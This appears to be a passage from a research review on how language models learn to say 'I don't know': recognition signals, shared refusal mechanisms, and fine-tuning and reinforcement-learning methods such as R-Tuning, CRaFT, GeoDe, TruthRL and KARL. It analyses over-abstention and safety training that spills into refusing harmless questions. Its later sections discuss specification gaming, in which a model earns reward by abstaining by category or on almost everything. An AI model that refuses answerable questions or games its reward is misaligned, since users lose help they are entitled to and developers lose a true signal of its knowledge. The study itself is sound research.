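Recognition can also be wrong. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of invented names. A model that relied on recognition to decide when to answer would answer questions about these people too.

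Some of what looks like recognition may come from the spelling of a name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. The number of tokens in an athlete's name alone distinguished famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 or 0.68, depending on the model.

### Unknown names and different kinds of fact

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models declined questions about invented names more often for some kinds of fact than for others. If the models simply declined questions about names they didn't recognise, the rates should have been equal. The researchers invented 200 names for each of 15 kinds of fact, such as a person's father, a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, and asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about them.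 They counted any specific answer as an error.

The models were more likely to invent an answer for some kinds of fact than for others. For example, one model placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius, while another said it had no information about the father of an invented Emily Brown. Lu and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how the model stores each kind of fact. For some, a single formula roughly converts the model's representation of the subject, *s*, into its representation of the answer, *o*:

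o ≈ Ws + b

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject, so if the formula works well for stars and constellations, the model can apply it to an invented star and get something that looks like a constellation. The researchers fitted the formula to real facts and measured how much closer it brought *s* to the right answer. The better it worked for a kind of fact, the more often the models invented answers of that kind, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84.

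This favours a category rule, where the category is the kind of fact and not the subject area. But guessing may also have been sensible. There are only seven continents, so a guess about the continent of an unfamiliar landmark has a fair chance of being right, while a guess at a stranger's father has almost none. When Lu and colleagues controlled for the effective number of possible answers, the link with the formula was still positive but no longer statistically clear. The models may therefore have been using the category as a prior.

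Most of the models also changed their policy when told to answer only if they knew the answer, and then invented few or no answers. All the names in this test were made up, so it can't show whether the models became more selective or just more cautious.

### Familiar names and wrong answers

A language model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because he is closely associated with the city, even though he was born in Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such errors are hard to detect by examining a model's internal workings, because the model produces them in much the same way as correct answers.

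Researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences, then measured how much each prediction changed when they blocked information from the name. They called a wrong answer "associated" if blocking the name changed the prediction more than it did for the average correct answer, and "unassociated" otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

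Suppose a model declined every question on which it would make an unassociated error and answered the rest. It would answer 40% of the questions and get 71% of those right, compared with 29% if it answered every question. With a penalty of 1 point for an error, it would score 2,100 points instead of −5,281. With a penalty of 3 points, it would score −712, which is worse than declining everything. A near-perfect recognition rule is therefore very useful when the penalty for an error is small, but not when it is large.

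This calculation makes the rule look better than it is. Many correct answers depended on the name less than the average correct answer did, so a model that used the researchers' cut-off would also decline to give those answers.

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals distinguished each type of error from correct answers:

| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC for unassociated errors | AUROC for associated errors |
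|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views work about as well as the model's own probabilities, which suggests that much of the apparent self-knowledge is information about fame that an outsider could have. The probe's 0.69 on associated errors shows that some information about the answer remains. The test may also exaggerate the problem. The model is probably confident in answers that depend strongly on the name, so the researchers may have selected the errors that are hardest to detect from confidence.

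They also trained the model to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to give its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those with unassociated errors, 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. So it was no more likely to decline questions it had got wrong about familiar names than questions it had got right. Training on invented terms could have a similar effect, because it also rewards the model for recognising names rather than checking facts.

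When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new ones. This favours the recognition rule over item-level uncertainty, at least for models with this kind of training.

But fame alone doesn't cause such errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions about scientists with two candidate names. Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, with one GPT model's error rate falling from 13.5% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the errors to particular associations, such as between a scientist and an award, which can outweigh the detail that decides the question. To know when to decline, a model would need to check that association, not just the name.

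### Refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety

Models also decline requests they classify as harmful, often in similar words. If the two kinds of refusal share internal mechanisms, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could also make it decline harmless factual questions. In September 2026, Son, Kim and colleagues tested for shared mechanisms in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*.

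They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, the prompts ask for the phone number of:

- a character in a novel, which the model should decline because no such number exists
- the Library of Congress, which it should answer
- a resident of the user's apartment building, which it should decline for privacy
- the building's management office, which it should answer

The researchers used three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each they had trained on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they subtracted the average activations for the prompts the model should answer from those for the prompts it should decline. This gave a "knowledge" direction and a "safety" direction. The two were similar, with a peak cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

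They also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common direction halfway between the two. This restates the cosine similarity c, because the figure always equals √((1 + c)/2). Even two unrelated directions (c = 0) would give 0.71.

A probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The differences between the two kinds of refusal became clear mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. Adding the direction for either kind of refusal to the model's activations made it refuse more prompts that it should answer, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma.

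Other studies also find overlap. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) identifies parts of a model involved in both safety refusals and false answers, and warns that training to reduce false answers can weaken safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for features shared by several kinds of refusal and features specific to each. It measures these features just before the model responds, so they may represent the decision to refuse more than the reason for it.

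### Does safety training spill over into trivia?

Son and colleagues' training results provide more direct evidence. They trained each model on knowledge refusals, on safety refusals, or on both in sequence, then tested it on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each cell below gives the share of questions the model declined, followed by its accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
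|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 17% / 76% | 25% / 60% | 12% / 78% |
| Safety only | 32% / 72% | 40% / 66% | 42% / 78% |
| Knowledge only | 40% / 86% | 45% / 80% | 37% / 85% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 30% / 83% | 44% / 79% | 24% / 88% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 50% / 84% | 44% / 73% | 45% / 79% |

Safety training alone made all three models decline many more trivia questions. The answers Llama and Gemma still gave were no more accurate than before, as would happen if they had declined at random. Qwen's answers were somewhat more accurate. Knowledge training made the answers of all three more accurate, so their refusals after that training were more selective.

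The order of training mattered most for harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models trained on safety and then knowledge refused 66–84% of such prompts, compared with 15–32% for models trained in the opposite order. Training on safety first also reduced scores on general tests. Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety training suppresses answers in general, which makes it harder for knowledge training to produce selective refusals.

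There may be a simpler explanation. The safety data also taught the models to answer harmless prompts that look dangerous. Models given only knowledge training refused 55–69% of these prompts. Safety training may have corrected this excess caution when it came last, but when knowledge training came last, there was no later training to correct it.

These results make it plausible that safety training also affects how models respond to factual questions, but they don't show that a shared mechanism is responsible. Safety training also lowered all three models' scores on the MMLU exam, so they may have given fewer correct answers partly because they became less capable. The researchers did not train a comparison model on unrelated data, which would have shown how much extra training of any kind changes refusals.

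The matched prompts are also little evidence about ordinary gaps in knowledge, because most of the knowledge refusals concern fictional or unverifiable things. A model can decline those requests because it doesn't recognise the name or detects that the request makes no sense. The shared direction may therefore play a smaller role when a model recognises Lincoln but can't recall who his barber was.

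The study also doesn't show that the extra refusals follow a category rule. If safety training taught the models to avoid dangerous subjects, they should decline trivia about poisons and weapons more often than trivia about football, even when equally confident in their answers. If it only made them more cautious, refusals should rise across all subjects. The published totals for TriviaQA can't distinguish between these two explanations.

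## What models learn from examples of "I don't know"

In Son and colleagues' experiment, examples of "I don't know" made models more selective about which trivia questions they answered, while safety training mostly made them more cautious. But depending on how researchers choose the examples, they can also teach models to abstain by category.

The usual method builds the examples from the model's own mistakes:

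1. Ask the model every question in a training set that comes with an answer key.
2. Mark each question as known if the model's answer is right and as unknown if it is wrong.
3. Keep the right answer as the target for known questions, and make "I don't know" the target for unknown ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets, which means continuing its training so that it becomes more likely to produce them.

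If a model answers that the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in music, its training target for that question becomes "I don't know", while a model that answers "physics" keeps that answer as its target. Unlike the labels in SelfAware, these targets depend on whether each model answers the question correctly.

### R-Tuning and the claim of a transferable skill

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of the method to train three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. In the main version, the target always contains the right answer, followed by "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones, so it does not teach a model to decline. A variant trains refusals by replacing the answer to unknown questions with a phrase such as "It is not known".

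The researchers conclude that refusal is a "meta-skill", which a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. They trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval, where they had higher average precision than models given ordinary fine-tuning. Average precision is calculated by ranking answers from most to least confident and averaging the running share that are right. It also rises when a model gets more questions right, so it does not isolate self-knowledge. HaluEval was also not very different from the training data. For example, one of its questions is which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and a question in HotpotQA, one of the five training sets, is which of two magazines started first.

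Models trained only on ParaRel transferred less consistently to new kinds of fact. Average precision in the new domains was 1 point higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest model, 3.5 points lower for the middle one and 13 points higher for the largest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested unanswerable questions, such as why mice can catch cats. The largest model declined 96–98% of them, compared with 2–12% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

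The variant that trains refusals provides better evidence, because the researchers report how often its models answered ordinary questions. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the published rates imply these results:

| Test questions | Answered, of those the original model got right | Answered, of those the original model got wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 83% | 16% | 87% |
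| ParaRel, new domains | 60% | 14% | 76% |
| MMLU, same subjects | 57% | 32% | 57% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 63% | 35% | 67% |

In the familiar ParaRel domains, the model separated known from unknown questions well, but ParaRel is a favourable case because the domain alone predicts much of a model's success there. In new domains, the model declined 40% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, up from 17%.

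The refusals were much less selective on MMLU, but they did not get worse on new subjects. This is evidence against a simple rule based on subject, since the training included no examples from the new subjects. A rule based on other visible features, such as whether a question needs a calculation, could still have carried over.

The smallest model did much worse. It originally got 21% of MMLU questions right, below the 25% expected from random guessing. After training, it declined almost every question. It answered only 6% of questions in the familiar subjects, and 22% of its answers were right.

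### How the examples can produce a category rule

In the example of domains A and B, the model gets 20 of the 100 questions in B right, so "I don't know" is the target for the other 80. If the model cannot tell which 20 it gets right, it minimises its training error by giving "I don't know" a probability of about 80% on every question in B. A model that gives its most probable reply will then decline all 100. In A, 80 of the targets are answers, so it will usually answer there. This behaviour is close to the category rule that scored 60 points in the earlier table.

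The method does not have to produce this outcome. If the model's internal state distinguishes the 20 known questions from the rest, the model can reduce its training error further by answering only those 20. But the topic is easy to recognise from a question's wording, and a rule based only on topic already fits 80% of the targets in each domain.

The mix of examples also affects how cautious the rule is. Suppose a developer keeps a share *a* of the known questions and a share *b* of the unknown ones. In a group of questions where the model is right with probability p, "I don't know" is the more common target when

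b(1 − p) > ap, that is, when p < b / (a + b).

The right-hand side acts as a threshold for answering. The threshold is 0.5 if the developer keeps every question, which suits a penalty of 1 point for an error. Keeping all the unknown questions but only a quarter of the known ones raises it to 0.8, which suits a penalty of 4 points. The mix of questions therefore implies a penalty for errors, which a developer who chose the mix for convenience may not realise.

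An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained models on 20,000 questions, varying the share that the models could already answer. As that share rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones, as they would if only their caution had changed.

### Similar questions with opposite targets

Training on examples of "I don't know" often makes models decline questions they could answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which such training cut the share of TriviaQA questions a model answered correctly from 45% to 29%. The paper attributes this over-abstention to two conflicts in the training data.

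A static conflict arises when two questions look alike inside the model but have opposite targets, because the model got one right and the other wrong. The researchers represented each question by the model's last-layer activations. They matched each unknown question with the most similar known question and counted a conflict if the cosine similarity was above 0.97. Such conflicts were common in several combinations of model and dataset. A model that cannot separate two such questions has to treat them the same way, which amounts to a category rule, although the categories are the model's own and may not match any subject a person would name.

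A dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the targets stay fixed. Halfway through, the model may be able to answer a question that was marked "I don't know" at the start. To look for such changes, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly with near certainty, then tested it again on the whole MMLU set. The probability of the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where it had started below 50%.

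This figure probably exaggerates the conflict. It includes rises as small as 10% to 12%, which would still leave the model getting the question wrong. Training that just made the model less sure of everything would also raise low probabilities and lower high ones. Consistent with this, the probability rose for only 13% of the questions that had started at 50% or above. On TriviaQA, where the researchers measured success over ten written answers, the model improved on 12% of the unknown questions.

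Their remedy, called CRaFT, filters the examples in two steps. It first discards unknown questions on which the model improved during the trial training. From the rest, it keeps the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. Certainty here means how consistent the model's outputs are, which for written answers is the similarity among ten sampled answers.

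The table gives the percentage of all questions that each model answered correctly, then the percentage it answered wrongly. The models tested on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, were trained only on TriviaQA.

| Model and test set | Before training | Plain method | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 |
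| LLaMA2-7B, NQ | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| LLaMA3-8B, NQ | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-abstention, but in seven of their eight combinations of model and test set it left the model with fewer right answers than the plain method did. It did raise their combined score in all eight. That score equals

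share right − share wrong × (share right before training / share wrong before training).

It therefore works like a penalty for errors, and the original model's accuracy determines the size of the penalty. For LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, the penalty is about 2 points per error. The original model always scores zero.

CRaFT made LLaMA3-8B more selective as well as more cautious on MMLU. Compared with the plain method, the model gave 10.6 fewer right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Withdrawing the same number of answers at random would have removed about 17 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.9 times the credit for a right one.

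The NQ results weaken the claim that refusal transfers between tasks. After training with the plain method, LLaMA3-8B declined 57% of NQ questions, but only 40% of the answers it still gave were correct, the same as before training. With CRaFT, 41% were correct. Training on TriviaQA may partly explain this by having damaged the model's other knowledge, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered accuracy to 30%. Refusal transferred better in LLaMA2-7B, whose accuracy rose from 29% to 37% with the plain method and to 41% with CRaFT.

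Another drawback of CRaFT's second filter is that it tends to drop confident errors from the training data, because it selects the unknown questions on which the model is least certain. This leaves few examples of declining to answer when the model would have given the same wrong answer every time. Zhang and colleagues had already tried using consistency alone by sampling ten answers per question and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure. Compared with marking by the answer key, this raised average precision in all six comparisons on ParaRel but in only two of six on MMLU.

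### Discarding examples near the boundary

An and colleagues use a different filter for a similar reason. A lucky guess can make an unknown question look known, and a formatting mistake can make a known question look unknown. They argue that these errors are concentrated in a "gray zone" where the model's internal state is ambiguous, and that removing examples in this zone would make the training signal clearer.

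Their method, GeoDe, uses 10,000 TriviaQA questions to train a probe that predicts from the model's hidden state whether it will be right. The probe draws a flat boundary between known and unknown questions. For each of the remaining training questions, the researchers measure the distance to that boundary:

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

Here x is the hidden state, and w and b are the numbers the probe learned. They keep the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary and use the probe's prediction to decide which ones get "I don't know" as their target. The probe was unreliable near the boundary, with an AUROC below 0.6 on the closest tenth of questions.

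The researchers score each model by combining how well it answers questions the original model got right with how well it declines those the original got wrong. A perfect score is 100. These are the results when the probe reads the hidden state before the model answers:

| Test set | Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | Llama3-8B, GeoDe | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
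| NQ | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

GeoDe's gains over R-Tuning are consistent but modest, and ambiguous examples seem to do limited harm. Qwen3-8B still scored 73.2 on TriviaQA when trained only on the quarter of questions nearest the boundary. Training with a simpler filter, which kept only questions where ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong, gave scores of 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on NQ. This filter achieved about half of GeoDe's improvement over R-Tuning without using a probe.

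GeoDe could also strengthen a category rule. It keeps the questions farthest from the boundary, which the probe rates as most clearly easy or hard, and the probe can base that rating on the topic or the fame of a name. If a model is weak in history, a question about Lincoln may lie close to the boundary because the topic suggests the model will fail and the name suggests it will succeed. Discarding that question removes an example that could teach the model to look beyond the topic. The better scores on the three new datasets show that the filter helps outside TriviaQA, but without a question-only predictor they don't show what the models are responding to.

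Tests on unanswerable questions suggest that familiarity affects whether a model abstains. Qwen3-8B declined 94.5% of questions about invented things with GeoDe and 78.2% with R-Tuning. On questions with a false premise about familiar things, like the one about mice, the rates were 67.6% and 67.5%. An and colleagues suggest that familiar names give models an illusion of knowledge. The two sets of questions are also unanswerable for different reasons, so familiarity may not fully explain why the results differ between them.

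A model can also get a higher combined score while abstaining too often. In a test where the prompt included a passage containing the answer, a version of GeoDe that uses the hidden state after the answer scored 69.3, against 63.7 for R-Tuning. It answered 55.8% of questions correctly and 9.2% incorrectly, compared with 61.0% and 11.8% for R-Tuning, so it lost two correct answers for each error it avoided. The researchers acknowledge that over-abstention remains an unsolved problem for this kind of training.

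### Training on invented terms

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, argue that methods based on models' mistakes teach them "what they do not know" when they should learn how to recognise a lack of knowledge. They propose training models instead on questions about things that don't exist, which nobody can know about.

One study used 676 invented terms that did not appear in three search engines or in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Each question combines an invented term with a real one. For example, one question is how negative publicity affects a company's reputation "in the midst of an information cascade flux". The target response is to explain publicity, then admit to having no information about the invented term. The training set also includes questions in which every term is real, so a model that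 declined every question would not match the target responses.

The experiment is unusually well controlled. The researchers took 68,856 ordinary training examples and replaced 13% of them with an equal number of new examples. They trained each of four models on both the original and the modified set, using 100 random combinations of settings, for 800 runs in total. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each in a base version and a version already trained to follow instructions.

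| Median change, in percentage points | Llama, base | Llama, instruct | Gemma, base | Gemma, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on invented terms | +0.19 | +1.15 | +24.95 | +25.91 |
| Accuracy of facts in biographies | +0.39 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| MMLU | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Explicit refusals on real terms | +0.10 | +0.19 | +1.84 | +1.41 |

The test questions came from topics that the training examples did not cover, so Gemma's large gain cannot come from a rule about which topics to decline. The training also included real and invented terms from the same topics. The training caused few unnecessary abstentions on real terms, and the models became less likely to omit those terms from their answers.

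The method may instead have replaced a rule about topics with a rule about strange wording. Gemma improved by about 25 points on invented terms but by less than 1 point on biographies of real people, which come closer to testing ordinary gaps in knowledge. A model that had learned to recognise any lack of knowledge should have improved more on the biographies. The invented terms, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", combine familiar words in unfamiliar, often technical-sounding ways. A model could learn to spot such combinations and still make up a name when asked who commanded the Baltic fortress.

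Internal measurements also support this conclusion. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel trained one probe to distinguish real terms from invented ones and another to distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from −0.015 to 0.020, so the directions were almost unrelated. The researchers consider this good news, because a model could become humbler without losing knowledge. But the result also suggests that the signal for invented terms is of little use in predicting whether a real question is too hard for the model. This is not conclusive, because two probes can use unrelated directions even when their outputs are correlated.

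One example suggests broader learning. When asked for a biography of the singer Liam Payne, two versions of Llama wrongly called him an actor. The version without the new examples then invented a film career for him, while the other stopped after a short account of his music. However, the researchers chose this example from the pair of runs with the largest difference in accuracy, so it isn't typical.

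A fairer test would use familiar names and vary only how well the model knows the fact, for example by asking for Lincoln's birthplace and his barber's name. A model that Cheang and colleagues trained to abstain failed a similar test.

### More cautious or more selective

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*, shows how training can raise correct abstention without improving a model's judgment. The models could search an older copy of the game's wiki, which contains the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 depend on pages created after March 2025, which that copy lacks. One of these questions is how much protection copper horse armor gives, when the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond.

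All the questions concern one game, and the researchers discarded questions that contained words such as "new" or "recently", so declining by topic would not help. The correct response to an unanswerable question is that the model lacks the information. Saying that copper horse armor doesn't exist counts as a failure, because the model has no way to establish that.

One study compared three models trained to abstain with the models they came from. Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its original, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Its developers trained it to answer only from retrieved documents. They used preference optimisation, which rewards one response over another, rather than R-Tuning's method based on mistakes. The result therefore shows a risk of abstention training in general, more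 than a flaw in R-Tuning.

A model can decline more unanswerable questions without getting better at telling them from answerable ones. Suppose it scores each question by how answerable it seems and declines those below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off makes it decline more questions of both kinds, but the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the two, stays the same. Better discrimination would let the model decline more unanswerable questions without declining more answerable ones.

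If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, Trust-Align 3B's two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78. A model with the same AUROC but a lower cut-off that declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions would attempt about 93% of the answerable ones. The researchers tested 40 combinations of model and settings with retrieved passages, and 39 of them attempted at least 92% of the answerable questions. If Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct attempted a similar share, its training may have changed little except how readily it declines to answer.

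Thakur and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing models. They look at the highest rate of correct abstention that any other model achieved while attempting at least a given share of answerable questions. The three trained models lay on or near this frontier, but not clearly beyond it. That can still be a poor bargain:

| Model, with retrieved passages | Attempted, of answerable questions | Correctly declined, of unanswerable questions |
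|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without step-by-step reasoning | 78.7% | 87.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without step-by-step reasoning | 95.7% | 83.3% |

Trust-Align 3B correctly abstains 6 percentage points more often than Gemma 4 31B, but it attempts fewer than half as many answerable questions. Because Trust-Align 3B is a much smaller model, this comparison does not show how much of the difference in attempts is due to its training.

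By contrast, giving the models passages from the wiki raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%, averaged over the 40 combinations, and also raised attempts at answerable questions from 90.6% to 97.3%. A change in caution alone would have moved the two rates in opposite directions, so the passages helped the models tell which questions they could answer.

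## What models learn when "I don't know" is rewarded

Fine-tuning on examples shows a model which response to give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If errors and abstentions earn the same reward, the model soon stops saying "I don't know". A ternary reward can prevent this, for example by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

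On that scale the answer threshold is 0.5, and a model can earn points by following a category rule.

### A successful case

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows averages across all four sets for models answering without retrieved documents. In this version of R-Tuning, the training target is "I don't know" for any question where none of 256 sampled responses is correct.

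| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong | Accuracy of its answers | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.1% / 53.1% | 38% | 22.7% / 61.4% | 27% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% / 33.5% | 37% | 9.8% / 11.3% | 46% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% / 63.3% | 37% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 29% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% / 20.5% | 60% | 18.6% / 12.9% | 59% |

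With the ternary reward, Llama gave less than half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. If it had withheld the same number of answers at random, its right answers would have fallen to about 19%. R-Tuning made Llama withhold nearly as many answers without making the answers it still gave more accurate.

These averages combine easy and hard question sets, so a category rule could explain part of the gain. After training, Llama answered 75% of the NQ questions but only 24% of the MuSiQue questions, which each require several facts. But within NQ, its wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% of questions while its right answers stayed at 44%. A rule based only on the question set could not have produced this change, though a narrower rule about types of NQ question might have.

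Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *r*, the answer threshold is (1 + *r*)/2. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

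The answers became more accurate as the threshold rose, so the model was not declining at random. The last increase in the threshold removed 6.1 right answers and 3.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. Withholding these answers was still worthwhile at a threshold of 0.75, because only 63% of them would have been right. Each row comes from a separate training run, so some of the differences may be noise.

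The learned caution also did not spread to every new task. Before training, Llama solved 83.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with the ternary reward declined only 2.7% of them, while the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right.

### Sixty points without item-level knowledge

Specification gaming means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Developers who reward abstention usually want the model to decline a question when its confidence in that particular answer is low. In the example with domains A and B, a model can earn 60 of the 100 attainable points by answering everything in A and nothing in B, without using its confidence in any particular answer.

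This is a mild form of gaming, because the intended behaviour would earn 40 more points. But training may not get the model from 60 points to 100. This argument is derived from the training method, and no one has reported such a result.

Wei and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

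Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model starts by answering nearly everything and can recognise a question's domain but not whether it knows the answer. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points per question in domain A and loses 0.6 in domain B. Training therefore makes abstention more common in B and keeps it rare in A.

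Once the model nearly always abstains in B, a typical group contains eight abstentions. They all receive a reward of 0, so no response has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. This also happens on the 20 questions in B that the model could answer correctly. The model would have to attempt these questions to learn that answering them is rewarded, and it now rarely does.

If the model still answers 1% of the time in B, about 8% of groups will contain an answer. One pass through the 100 questions would then give about 1.5 such groups from the 20 known questions and 6 from the 80 unknown ones. Training pushes up a right answer among seven abstentions and pushes down a wrong one by the same amount. If the model cannot tell the two sorts of question apart, the downward pushes outweigh the upward ones by four to one.

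Learning stalls in A for the opposite reason. When the model answers one of its 20 unknown questions eight times and is wrong each time, every response earns −1, so all eight have zero advantage. The model can learn to decline that question only if it samples an abstention.

The outcome depends on whether the model's tendency to abstain already varies with its confidence when training starts. If it does, the model will keep answering some of the questions in B that it knows the answers to while it learns to decline the others. It may then score above 60 points, as the TruthRL models perhaps did.

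A poor grader can teach a model to abstain on almost every question, which is worse than abstaining by category. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with a simple rule-based one, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A rule-based grader probably rejects many right answers because of their wording. If it rejects enough of them, abstaining on everything earns the most reward.

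### The abstention trap

A single update shows how quickly abstention can spread. Suppose the model responds to a question eight times, with seven errors at −1 and one abstention at 0. The average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so

advantage of the abstention = (0 + 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65

advantage of each error = (−1 + 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38.

Training strongly reinforces the abstention even if the model might have found the right answer on a ninth attempt. If one of the wrong answers had been right, its advantage would be +2.33, but the abstention's would still be +0.90. Training discourages abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

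That suits a threshold of 0.5 if the model's knowledge is fixed. But models also become more accurate during reinforcement learning, and an early push towards abstention can prevent this. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, call the result the abstention trap. They found that most sampled groups that mixed abstentions with other answers contained no correct ones, as in the worked example, so early training pushed strongly towards abstaining.

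Llama 3.1 8B, trained on NQ with the ternary reward, lost accuracy early in training at every batch size tested. Batch size is the amount of data in each update. At the smallest size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

KARL, their remedy, makes the reward depend on whether any response in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers get 1, and errors and abstentions both get −1. If none is, abstentions get 1 and errors get −1. In the first stage of training, half of the data uses this reward, and the other half gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. On that other half, a group with only errors and abstentions doesn't train the model toward either, because every response gets 0. In the second stage, all the data uses KARL's reward.

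The table gives the percentages of questions that Llama answered correctly and incorrectly. It was trained only on NQ.

| Test set | Before training | Ternary reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 38.7 / 55.3 | 34.9 / 11.5 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
| TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 55.8 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | 81.7 / 18.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

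KARL kept many right answers that the ternary reward lost, most clearly in biomedicine, but it also allowed more errors on every dataset. On NQ, it gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than the ternary reward, so it scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 points. For Qwen2.5 7B on NQ, the ternary reward scored higher even at a penalty of 1 point (6.8 points per 100 questions against 2.1).

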